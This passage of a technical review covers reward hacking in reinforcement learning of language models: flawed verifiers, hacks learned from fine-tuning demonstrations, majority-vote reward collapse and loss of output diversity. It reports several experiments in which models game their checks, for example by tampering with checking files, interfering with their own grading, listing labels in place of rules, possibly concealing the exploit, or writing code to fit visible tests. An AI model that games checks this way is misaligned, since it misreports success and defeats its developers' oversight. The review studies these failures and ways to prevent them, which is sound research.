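| Model | Hard tasks solved with a valid rule | Shortcuts, medium tier | Shortcuts, hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 14 | 18 |
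| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hard tasks. With GPT-5 mini, higher reasoning effort produced both more shortcuts and more valid rules.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the eight models they class as not trained on rule-based rewards, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to models with such training. The comparison is suggestive but has several weaknesses. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT models, so their classification is presumed. OLMo-3 7B and 32B were trained on rule-based rewards but took no shortcuts. Only about half of the Ministral models' responses had valid syntax, which left them fewer chances to pass either check. The two 32B OLMo models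 allow a closer comparison, since OLMo-3.1 32B had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B, and it took 13 shortcuts across all four tiers.

Some of GPT-5's shortcuts were written as rules, but their conditions named individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that this may reflect pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 was asked for a rule, and a list written as a rule is closer to that format than a plain list. The responses alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

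A training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on these tasks for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. The first run used the ordinary verifier and the second used the renaming verifier. In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. This was hacking in the broad sense, since the score for valid rules stalled but did not fall. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. With only one run of each kind, it isn't clear how much the timing or size of the gap would vary by chance.

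### Hacks that start in fine-tuning data

A hack can also enter the model before reinforcement learning begins. In the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, the model must combine a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It receives two files, one stating the problem and one checking the answer, and returns both. The training reward depends on whether the returned check passes, so a model can earn it by changing the check or the problem. A separate program, not used in training, scores the answer against the original problem, so the exact hacking rate is known at every step.

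When Khalifa and colleagues applied GRPO directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to hack. The other six improved at the arithmetic despite the flawed reward. This somewhat supports the view that rules are robust in practice, even when they have a loophole.

They then fine-tuned models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. As is common, they kept every solution that passed the check, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the files, without being asked, when it couldn't find an answer. After fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate near zero. But during reinforcement learning, two of the six models that had resisted hacking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Their true accuracy also fell, so this was hacking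 in the strict sense. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

The best evidence that the demonstrations caused the hacking is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked at all when the hacks were filtered out before fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning stayed the same. Its true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any condition tested with that model.

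The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 solutions each time and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Higher shares led to earlier hacking in all three of the 3-billion-parameter models they tested. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% even with 5%, or 100 hacks. Its rate had stayed below 20% after the first data set, which contained nearly 190 hacks among many more honest solutions.

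Honest demonstrations may offer some protection. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture, whereas the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% with no fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues did not train on a fixed-size data set with no hacks, which would have tested this directly. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with 10% hacking demonstrations and likewise found that training on the flawed reward quickly produced hacking.

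To see whether the habit carried over to other tasks, Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had exploited them, for example by returning the expected values without computing anything. These are the shares it flagged:

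| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | not given (3% after fine-tuning) | 17% |

On harder problems from the programming site LeetCode, the final rates were 10% to 14%. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to tamper with the check, but on HumanEval it instead wrote answers to fit the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models learned a general disposition to exploit the reward.

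The increase is large, but its exact size is uncertain for two reasons. The judge's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). And the rate counts only solutions that pass the visible tests, so it would also rise if a model became worse at solving problems honestly. A further run, in which the researchers penalized hacks during training on the arithmetic task, supports the disposition reading. The more they penalized hacking there, the less Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on HumanEval, with the rate falling from 38% to 15%.

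### From a rare behaviour to a dominant one

Reinforcement learning can also amplify a hack that almost never occurs at first, even without demonstrations of it. Khalifa and colleagues cite a related environment in which Qwen3-4B learns to solve medium and hard LeetCode problems. The environment's designers left a loophole that lets a solution interfere with its own grading, but the prompt doesn't mention the loophole or encourage its use.

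Before training, the model hacked or attempted to hack in only 0.09% of responses. During training with GRPO and 16 responses per problem, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, the model hacked in 79% of its responses to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still attempted the hack. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked. The test problems changed a name that the model could have memorized in training, so the model had learned more than a fixed string.

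GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain the speed. If the batch size of 256 counts responses, the starting rate is one hack attempt every four or five steps. On a hard problem, the other 15 responses in the group may all fail, so the hack receives a large advantage as the only success. On such problems the hacked share is close to 1 from the start, even though hacks are a tiny fraction of all responses.

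Moya and colleagues use the term leakage for cases where learning from correct responses promotes hacks. In one example, the designers tried a countermeasure that excluded every successful hack from the updates, using perfect knowledge of which responses were hacks. The hacking rate still crept up to 0.9%. Correct solutions that also contained an attempted hack still earned reward, and these attempts became more common.

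The result also depends on the prompt's wording. In a single run with a prompt that described the grading in more detail, the final hacking rate was about 21%. The model still found the loophole, but confusion about what the grader expected may have contributed to the higher rate in the main runs.

### What planted loopholes can show about accidental ones

When researchers plant a loophole, they know exactly which responses exploit it, so they can trace a change in behaviour to a single change in the reward or the data. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can find a loophole and that an initially rare hack can become dominant, but they can't show how often ordinary verifiers contain loopholes that are as easy to exploit.

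Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied accidental errors in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with either the original or the extended tests as the reward, and ran each condition with five seeds. Zhang publicly preregistered the main hypotheses and the analysis plan.

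The original tests inflated training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did almost no visible harm to the model. On new tasks, models trained with the extended tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Among the programs that the original tests accepted, the share that failed the extended tests did not grow during training, even when training continued to 800 steps. In two other small models, this share stayed flat or declined over the 400 steps.

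The tests had real gaps, so a lack of gaps does not explain this result. Zhang examined all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extended tests and judged 48% to be truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extended tests or disputes over what the task required. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so all of the positive advantage went to suspect code.

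One explanation is that accidental gaps in unit tests differ from task to task. On the task whose tests most persistently accepted wrong programs, Zhang found 55 such programs, all different. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests that the tests were accepting mistakes the models already made rather than causing new ones. In the planted environments, by contrast, one trick works on every problem. Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between shared and separate wrong answers in a small transformer.

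Helff and colleagues' results on logic tasks fit this explanation. Nobody planted the flaw in their verifier, but listing the labels works on every task, and the behaviour spread during training. How widely a hack applies may therefore matter more than whether someone planted the loophole. The existing experiments don't isolate this factor in large models, since they also differ in task, model and length of training.

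The hacks in the arithmetic and LeetCode environments also require a response that can alter its own grading. A verifier that runs its tests separately from the model's code prevents these hacks, although Khalifa and colleagues note that some production systems allow similar access.

Zhang's reassuring result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for at most 800 steps. In Helff and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the gap appeared only around step 250, and OLMo-3 32B showed no shortcuts until its developers extended its training. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find a general trick that a small model never samples.

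Developers can look for exploitable flaws before training starts. Zhang drew 16 responses per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward suspect programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Sampling is less suited to rare hacks. At the LeetCode hack's starting rate of 0.09%, 4,000 responses would contain about four attempts, which a developer could easily dismiss. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means testing it directly with generated inputs. This can reveal a fault even if the untrained model never triggers it.

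## Controlled experiments in which the model's own majority answer is the reward

With majority-vote reward, the training program samples several responses to a problem, finds their most common final answer, and gives a reward of 1 to each response that ends in that answer and 0 to the others. The accepted answer can change as the model changes, whereas the flawed verifiers in the preceding experiments applied the same rule throughout training. Developers can use this method on problems without stored solutions, but the model's mistakes then affect which answer is rewarded.

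Of the eight responses used earlier to illustrate answer entropy, four gave 12, two gave 10, one gave 9 and one gave 15. A majority vote rewards 12, so GRPO gives the four responses that answered 12 an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. If the right answer is 10, the update makes 12 more likely and both correct responses less likely. Only one answer passes on each problem, so if correctness is judged only by the final answer, the hacked share on a problem is 0 when the majority is right and 1 when it is wrong.

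### Why one fixed answer earns full reward

With majority-vote reward, a response can earn at most 1, and all responses to a problem earn 1 when they agree. A model therefore gets the same maximum reward whether it always answers correctly, answers "1" to every problem, or has a fixed wrong answer for each problem.

Which of these outcomes training reaches depends on where the model starts and what it can learn most easily. Answering "1" to every prompt takes no reasoning, and it may also benefit from the sharing between prompts that Li and colleagues found in their small transformer.

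### How each update strengthens the majority

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, on a single problem, training on majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, which is reward hacking if that answer is wrong. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) work out how fast the probability converges under TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a 2025 method that applies majority-vote reward to unlabelled problems, often the test problems themselves.

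Their objective is the KL-penalized one from the filtering baseline, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Let p_k be the probability that a response gives the majority answer after k steps. If each step reached the best policy under this objective, the probability would become

p_(k+1) = p_k · e^(1/β) / (p_k · e^(1/β) + 1 − p_k)

Each ideal step multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72, so an answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93 over three steps. The increase is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

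The calculation treats the policy at the start of each step as the new reference. If the reference remained the original model, as it does in many training runs, the probability would stop at 0.64. This limit rarely matters because developers use much smaller penalties. At β = 0.04, the factor is e^25, and a single ideal step takes the probability from 0.40 to almost exactly 1.

Theorem 1 in the same paper extends the result to repeated updates under two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same throughout training, which requires enough samples, and every update must raise that answer's probability. The probability then converges to 1, and the gap to 1 is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step. Training therefore converges to the ideal filter described earlier, with the first majority vote as the verifier.

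The stated rate describes ideal updates better than actual ones. He et al. note that an actual update moves only part of the way to the optimum, and a probability can rise at every step yet level off below 1. The assumption of a stable majority can also fail when each vote uses few samples. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely answer wins outright in about 17% of votes with eight samples and about 4% with 64.

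Applied to each problem separately, the theorem doesn't predict a general collapse. In an invented set, the model's majority answer is right on 60% of problems and wrong on the rest:

| Problems | Correct, before | Majority answer, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right (60%) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Majority wrong (40%) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **All** | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

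Reward rises from 0.62 to 1 and correctness from 0.50 to 0.60. The hacked share also rises, from 0.32 to 0.40, so over the whole set this is hacking only in the broad sense. On the problems with a wrong majority, however, correctness falls to zero. Final accuracy equals the share of problems on which the first vote was right. For overall accuracy to fall close to zero, the majority would have to switch from right to wrong on many problems, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. The theorem therefore explains why the model becomes more certain, but a complete collapse can happen only if updates on one problem change the answers to others.

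### Early gains and later collapse

Self-rewarded training (SRT), another method from 2025, uses majority-vote reward in ordinary reinforcement learning on large problem sets. Early in training, SRT models did about as well as models trained on true labels on three sets of competition problems (AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). Their majority votes also became more accurate, which gave them better labels for the next updates. The majority answer can therefore improve during training, which again departs from the theorem's assumption.

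With longer training on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate, and its performance eventually collapsed. The collapsed model wrote seemingly random text followed by the same answer, such as "the solution is 1", for every problem. Collapse came sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH-12K set. The developers suggest that when problems are hard, it is easier for a model to abandon what it learned in pretraining and optimize for agreement than to learn to solve them.

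They also tried computing the majority labels once, with the starting model, and keeping them fixed. This made training much more stable and reached accuracy comparable to SRT's. Both versions learned from the model's own imperfect labels, which suggests that continually updating the labels is a cause of the instability. Fixed labels work like an answer key with some wrong entries, so a model that starts to answer "1" everywhere earns no reward on problems where the key has a different answer.

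Training SRT on only the third of DAPO that was easiest for the starting model also delayed hacking. Difficulty was measured either by the model's accuracy or by the share of its answers that matched the majority, which needs no labels. With either measure, training did not collapse over three passes through the data, and performance approached that of training with true labels on all of DAPO. Early stopping was another option. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to choose a good checkpoint.

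He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On DAPO, majority-vote training at first matched or exceeded training with true labels on AMC 2023 and both AIME sets. Later, the reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell. "Reward accuracy", the share of responses whose reward matches the one a true answer key would give, also fell, which directly shows hacking in the strict sense.

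To test whether poor settings caused the collapse, they varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem. Performance eventually fell under nearly all settings. A longer run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that the limit is probably fundamental. That seems fair for this model and data set, but tuning settings on a 1.7-billion-parameter model can't establish that every model will collapse.

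*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports the general pattern with other models. Majority voting gave lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized for mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps, as its responses converged on a single output.

### Five rewards taken from the model itself

Majority voting is one of several ways to reward a model without labels. He and colleagues compared it with four rewards that measure the model's confidence in its own text. Separate tuning of each method makes the comparison fairer, and they failed in three different ways:

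| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
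| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty over the next token | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short responses because every additional token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. The two entropy rewards use averages, so adding text doesn't automatically lower the score, but a model can raise it by repeating tokens that are almost certain to follow one another. Majority voting avoids both problems because it scores only the final answer, and it was among the slowest to degrade.

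Self-certainty was equally slow in these runs, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that it caused collapse in every setting tested. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on the model, the data or the tuning.

### Small problem sets and wrong training answers

Training on one problem at a time removes the influence of other problems. He et al. did this with 25 randomly chosen problems from MATH500, training a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 passes. They compared the model's answers before and after training under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, the model just became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not it was correct.

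This fits the theorem, in which a model strengthens its existing preference, but these runs used trajectory-level entropy as the reward, so they test majority voting only by analogy. In six further runs with the same reward, each on a single problem where the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, two unseen problems went from wrong to right. The same two problems had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may be unusually easy to correct, and the result doesn't show how often training on one problem helps with others.

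Under majority voting, hacking also depended on the size of the training set. The researchers trained for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO. Training remained stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to hacking. When they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

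SRT's developers base their explanation on their own test-time runs, which remained stable on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all responses to a problem agree, the model learns nothing more from it under GRPO. This soon happens for every problem in a small set, while a large set still has problems on which agreement can rise. He and colleagues propose that a small set lets the model adjust its answers locally, without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original, about half that of the model trained on 512 problems.

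The two explanations are compatible, but collapse doesn't require a constant supply of new problems. The model still collapsed when it was trained on a set of 512 problems for 600 steps of 32 problems each, or about 38 passes through the set.

In a more extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer across 64 samples was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of the responses. Training used votes of eight samples, so a few early majority answers were right by chance. After 100 steps, all the majority answers were wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The model can't have learned the improvement from correct majority answers. Earlier work that He and colleagues discuss attributes early gains under such rewards to learning the right output format, which could explain part of the result. Better benchmark scores are therefore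 weak evidence that the training reward was accurate.

### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

Models differ in how long they can train on majority-vote rewards before collapsing. In He and colleagues' comparison on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. This result is a reason for caution about the paper's claim that collapse is inevitable, though the model might have collapsed in a longer run.

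He et al. measure these differences with the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later tended to improve more from ordinary reinforcement learning on true labels. This correlation was stronger than the one for the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common estimate of how much a model could gain from training. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Testing all of them took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs.

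This could save developers a lot of computation, but seven models are a small sample. The collapse steps also form two clusters, three models between 14 and 22 and four between 112 and 195, so the correlation could partly reflect a broad difference between two kinds of model. The training itself needs no true labels, but finding the collapse step does, although He and colleagues say the measure needs none. They define the step by reward accuracy, which compares the model's rewards with true ones.

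### Taking the vote away from the current model

If the current model's votes drive the collapse, one remedy is to take the answer from a somewhat different model or from a different version of the question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries both. In the first variant, the model answers each question in its original wording and in a rephrased form, and the majority answer from each version is used to score responses to the other. The second variant takes votes from a "teacher", a running average of the model's past parameters that changes more slowly than the model itself. The third combines the two.

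They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, with these results on four benchmarks:

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both combined | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
| True labels | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

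All three variants beat majority voting on the first three benchmarks but did slightly worse on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that Co-rewarding can surpass training on true labels, but in this table it does so only on GSM8K. GSM8K's school-level word problems are easier than those in MATH, so the untrained model's 27.8% there probably reflects trouble with the answer format more than with the mathematics. Across their experiments, Co-rewarding beat other label-free methods by 3.31% on average. They also report stable training without collapse, which is more relevant here than a small difference in final scores.

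*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) begins by defining reward noise as the average absolute difference between each response's reward and the reward it would get if graded against the true answer. A majority vote has no noise when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, the noise equals the share of majority responses plus the share of correct ones, because both groups get the opposite of the reward they should. In the group of eight, if the right answer is 10, four responses give the wrong majority answer and two give the right one, so the noise is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. Reward noise tends to grow as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

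A softer reward can reduce the damage. Suppose each response is rewarded with the share of samples that gave the same answer. The 12s then get 0.5, the 10s get 0.25 and the others get 0.125, and the noise falls to 0.47. But if 12 is right, the soft reward has a noise of 0.34, while a majority vote has none.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic with artificial errors in the rewards. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong responses did more harm than failing to reward correct ones, which agrees with Egashira and colleagues' results for altered checkers. As training went on, the errors from majority voting shifted towards rewarding wrong responses.

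Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), trains two models on different problems and pools their votes. It relies more on the majority answer when the two models are confident, and more on the soft reward when they aren't. It also uses fewer majority responses for training when confidence is low. At the end, it merges the two models into one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, the averages over six competition-style benchmarks were:

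| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model judging answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Soft vote | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True labels | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Tan and colleagues describe RLER as better in relative terms than the best earlier label-free method by 6.2% (2.2 points) and within 3.6% (1.4 points) of training on true labels. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, accuracy fell most without the second model, which supports the idea that the benefit comes from votes from outside the current model. But pass@8 was lower after training with any of the label-free methods, including RLER, than in the untrained model.

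Neither Co-rewarding nor RLER removes the solution in which the model gives the same answer to every question. A model that always answers "1" also answers "1" when a question is rephrased. A slowly updated teacher eventually gives the same answers as its student, and two models that both answer "1" agree perfectly. Both methods make this solution harder to reach, which may be enough for a training run of limited length. SRT's fixed labels do remove it, but they can't improve as the model does.

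### When the model also writes the problems

In self-play, one copy or role of a model, the questioner, writes problems and another, the solver, answers them. R-Zero, described by He and colleagues, trains the solver by majority vote and rewards the questioner for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident. These problems leave the solver room to learn, but its majority answers are more likely to be wrong than on easy problems.

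Self-play can also fail because of the problems it generates. In *OCNR*, Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that performance sometimes improves for several rounds and then declines. They trace this to questioners that increasingly write problems similar to those the solver has already seen. Ordinary repetition penalties can miss this trend if the wording varies. OCNR therefore uses the solver's internal representations to train a detector on past problems, and penalizes the questioner for new problems that are too similar to past ones. The researchers report that this prevents the decline on mathematics and coding benchmarks and lets models keep improving for more rounds.

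*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach. It sorts questions into clusters, gives a bonus for questions from rare clusters, and carries the cluster counts over from one round to the next. A question the solver can't answer earns nothing, however rare it is, so the questioner can't collect the bonus with strange but useless problems.

Novelty rewards change which problems the solver practises on but don't make its labels more accurate. If the solver is rewarded for matching its own majority answer, a wrong majority answer to a new problem still earns full reward. Reward curves may not reveal these wrong labels or a decline in the quality of the problems. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that rewards can improve steadily while the generated problems become unstable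 or degenerate.

### Whether external checks escape the limit

He et al. argue that a reward derived from the model itself can't move it far beyond what it already knows, and that external checks are more promising. A compiler or proof checker applies the same standard however much the model changes. The argument is sound for the fixed-answer solution, because with a correct answer key, a model that always answers "1" earns a reward only on problems whose answer is 1.

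Their experiment is a less direct test, because its check is another judgement by the model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on Countdown, the same kind of arithmetic task that Khalifa and colleagues used. After writing a solution, the model was prompted to judge whether it was correct, and that verdict was the reward. This led to higher accuracy than trajectory-level entropy did. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the policy trying to exploit the judge, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while true performance kept improving.

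Self-judgement probably worked here because Countdown solutions are much easier to check than to find. It also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two judging prompts, whereas the instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. In Tan and colleagues' runs on competition problems, where checking an answer takes more work, the model trained with the judging method ended at about half the accuracy of the untrained model.

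Even an external check can have flaws. Khalifa and colleagues' models, for example, learned to alter the checking file. Training can also break down without any sign of a faulty check. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming, with a program grading the code as right or wrong. Pass@1 peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero.

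External checks therefore remove the incentive to agree on a wrong answer, but accuracy can still rise and then fall during training. In the programming runs, the models got worse on the measure that training was meant to improve, whereas in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

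## How loss of output diversity relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking and diversity collapse are distinct problems, though they can occur together, as in a model that answers "1" to every question and loses both accuracy and variety. Variety can also fall when the verifier makes no mistakes, and a model can give varied responses while earning reward for unsound reasoning.

### Losing variety under a correct reward

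Some loss of diversity is a normal result of learning. If half of a model's answers to a problem are right and the rest are spread over several wrong values, training should remove the wrong ones, which reduces answer entropy to zero. The loss is harmful when the model stops using correct methods, or stops producing occasional right answers to problems it rarely solves.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) traces the loss of correct solutions to two biases in the KL-penalized objective. Under "reinforcement bias", each correct solution gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. Like ideal filtering, this bias alone doesn't change the mix of correct responses. "Selection bias" does change it, because training rewards only the correct solutions that the model samples. If two correct solutions have probabilities of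 0.4 and 0.1, eight samples miss the first about 2% of the time and the second about 43% of the time.

Gradient training favours common solutions even without sampling noise. In the softmax model from the theory section, the more common of two accepted responses gets the larger boost. If the hack in the hard-prompt example were a second correct method, its share of correct responses would rise from 80% to 96% under the same equations as accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.95.

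Self-training can lose solution methods by chance, even when no method has an advantage. Suppose a model uses four correct methods for a problem equally often, and each training round keeps eight correct responses and refits the model to match their mix of methods exactly. The probability that none of the eight uses a given method is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, so the first round loses 0.4 methods on average. The chance that two random responses use different methods falls by an eighth per round on average, from 0.75 to 0.38 after five rounds and 0.20 after ten. If each round kept 64 responses, it would still be 0.64 after ten rounds. A real model doesn't copy the proportions in its training data exactly, so a method missing from the kept responses may become rarer without disappearing.

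### How variety changes during training

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tracked variety over nine rounds of fine-tuning on accepted solutions, starting from Mistral-7B. Besides pass@32, they measured pass@32-4, the share of problems for which 32 samples include at least four different correct responses. These are their results on MATH:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@32-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data set's own solutions | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
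| Accepted solutions, filtered by final answer | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| The same, also filtered by a step-scoring model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

With the answer filter alone, the model produced four different correct responses to more problems than the baseline did, but at least one correct response to fewer problems. The proportion of distinct equations among its correct responses also fell sharply during training. Zeng and colleagues suspect that filtering by final answer favours similar lines of reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version with the same filter but longer rounds reached a pass@32 of 63.4. B-STaR, which adjusts the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold in each round, did best on all three measures.

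Variety in wording and meaning can fall without any loss in pass@k. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) ran six rounds of DPO on the same base model, using answer matching to label the responses. Both kinds of variety declined, but the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts stayed stable. Drawing 50 candidates per problem instead of 10 made the decline worse, although training used at most five pairs per problem in each new batch. With 50 candidates on GSM8K and pairs drawn from all earlier rounds, choosing pairs that differed from one another raised a measure of distinct wording in correct responses from 0.309 to 0.448, while accuracy barely changed.

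The loss of diversity can also spread between problems. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared GRPO training with drawing the same number of samples from the untrained model. Training solved problems faster at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more of the training set. GRPO learns nothing from the rewards on a problem while every response to it fails, so this shouldn't have happened if problems didn't affect one another. On unsolved problems, the model in training also gave fewer distinct answers than the untrained model. Learning to solve some problems had apparently narrowed its answers to the rest, much as sharing between prompts helped a common wrong answer spread in Li and colleagues' small transformer.

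To counter the loss of diversity, Song and colleagues add a bonus for answers that the model has rarely given to a problem. A plain bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test results. Versions that also penalized frequent answers outperformed ordinary GRPO on nearly all measures, averaged over three seeds. The bonus is itself a proxy that training can exploit, because a model could earn it by attaching unusual answers to the same reasoning. To prevent this "bonus hacking", as they call it, Song and colleagues apply the bonus only to the reasoning and not directly to the final answer.

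### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates go to problems where they can no longer improve pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope with respect to p is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The slope shrinks rapidly as p grows. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers.

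Chen and colleagues therefore regard a problem as nearly saturated once one of eight responses succeeds. This is a little too strong, because a problem with a 1% chance of success per response has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight, yet its pass@256 is only 0.92. The argument also depends on the kind of spread that Song and colleagues found. Concentrating on one correct solution doesn't lower pass@256 on the solved problem itself, so any decline must come from other problems.

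Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH for 20 passes through the data, with eight responses per problem. The share of problems it solved in seven or eight of those responses rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 barely changed between the fifth pass and the twentieth, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved.

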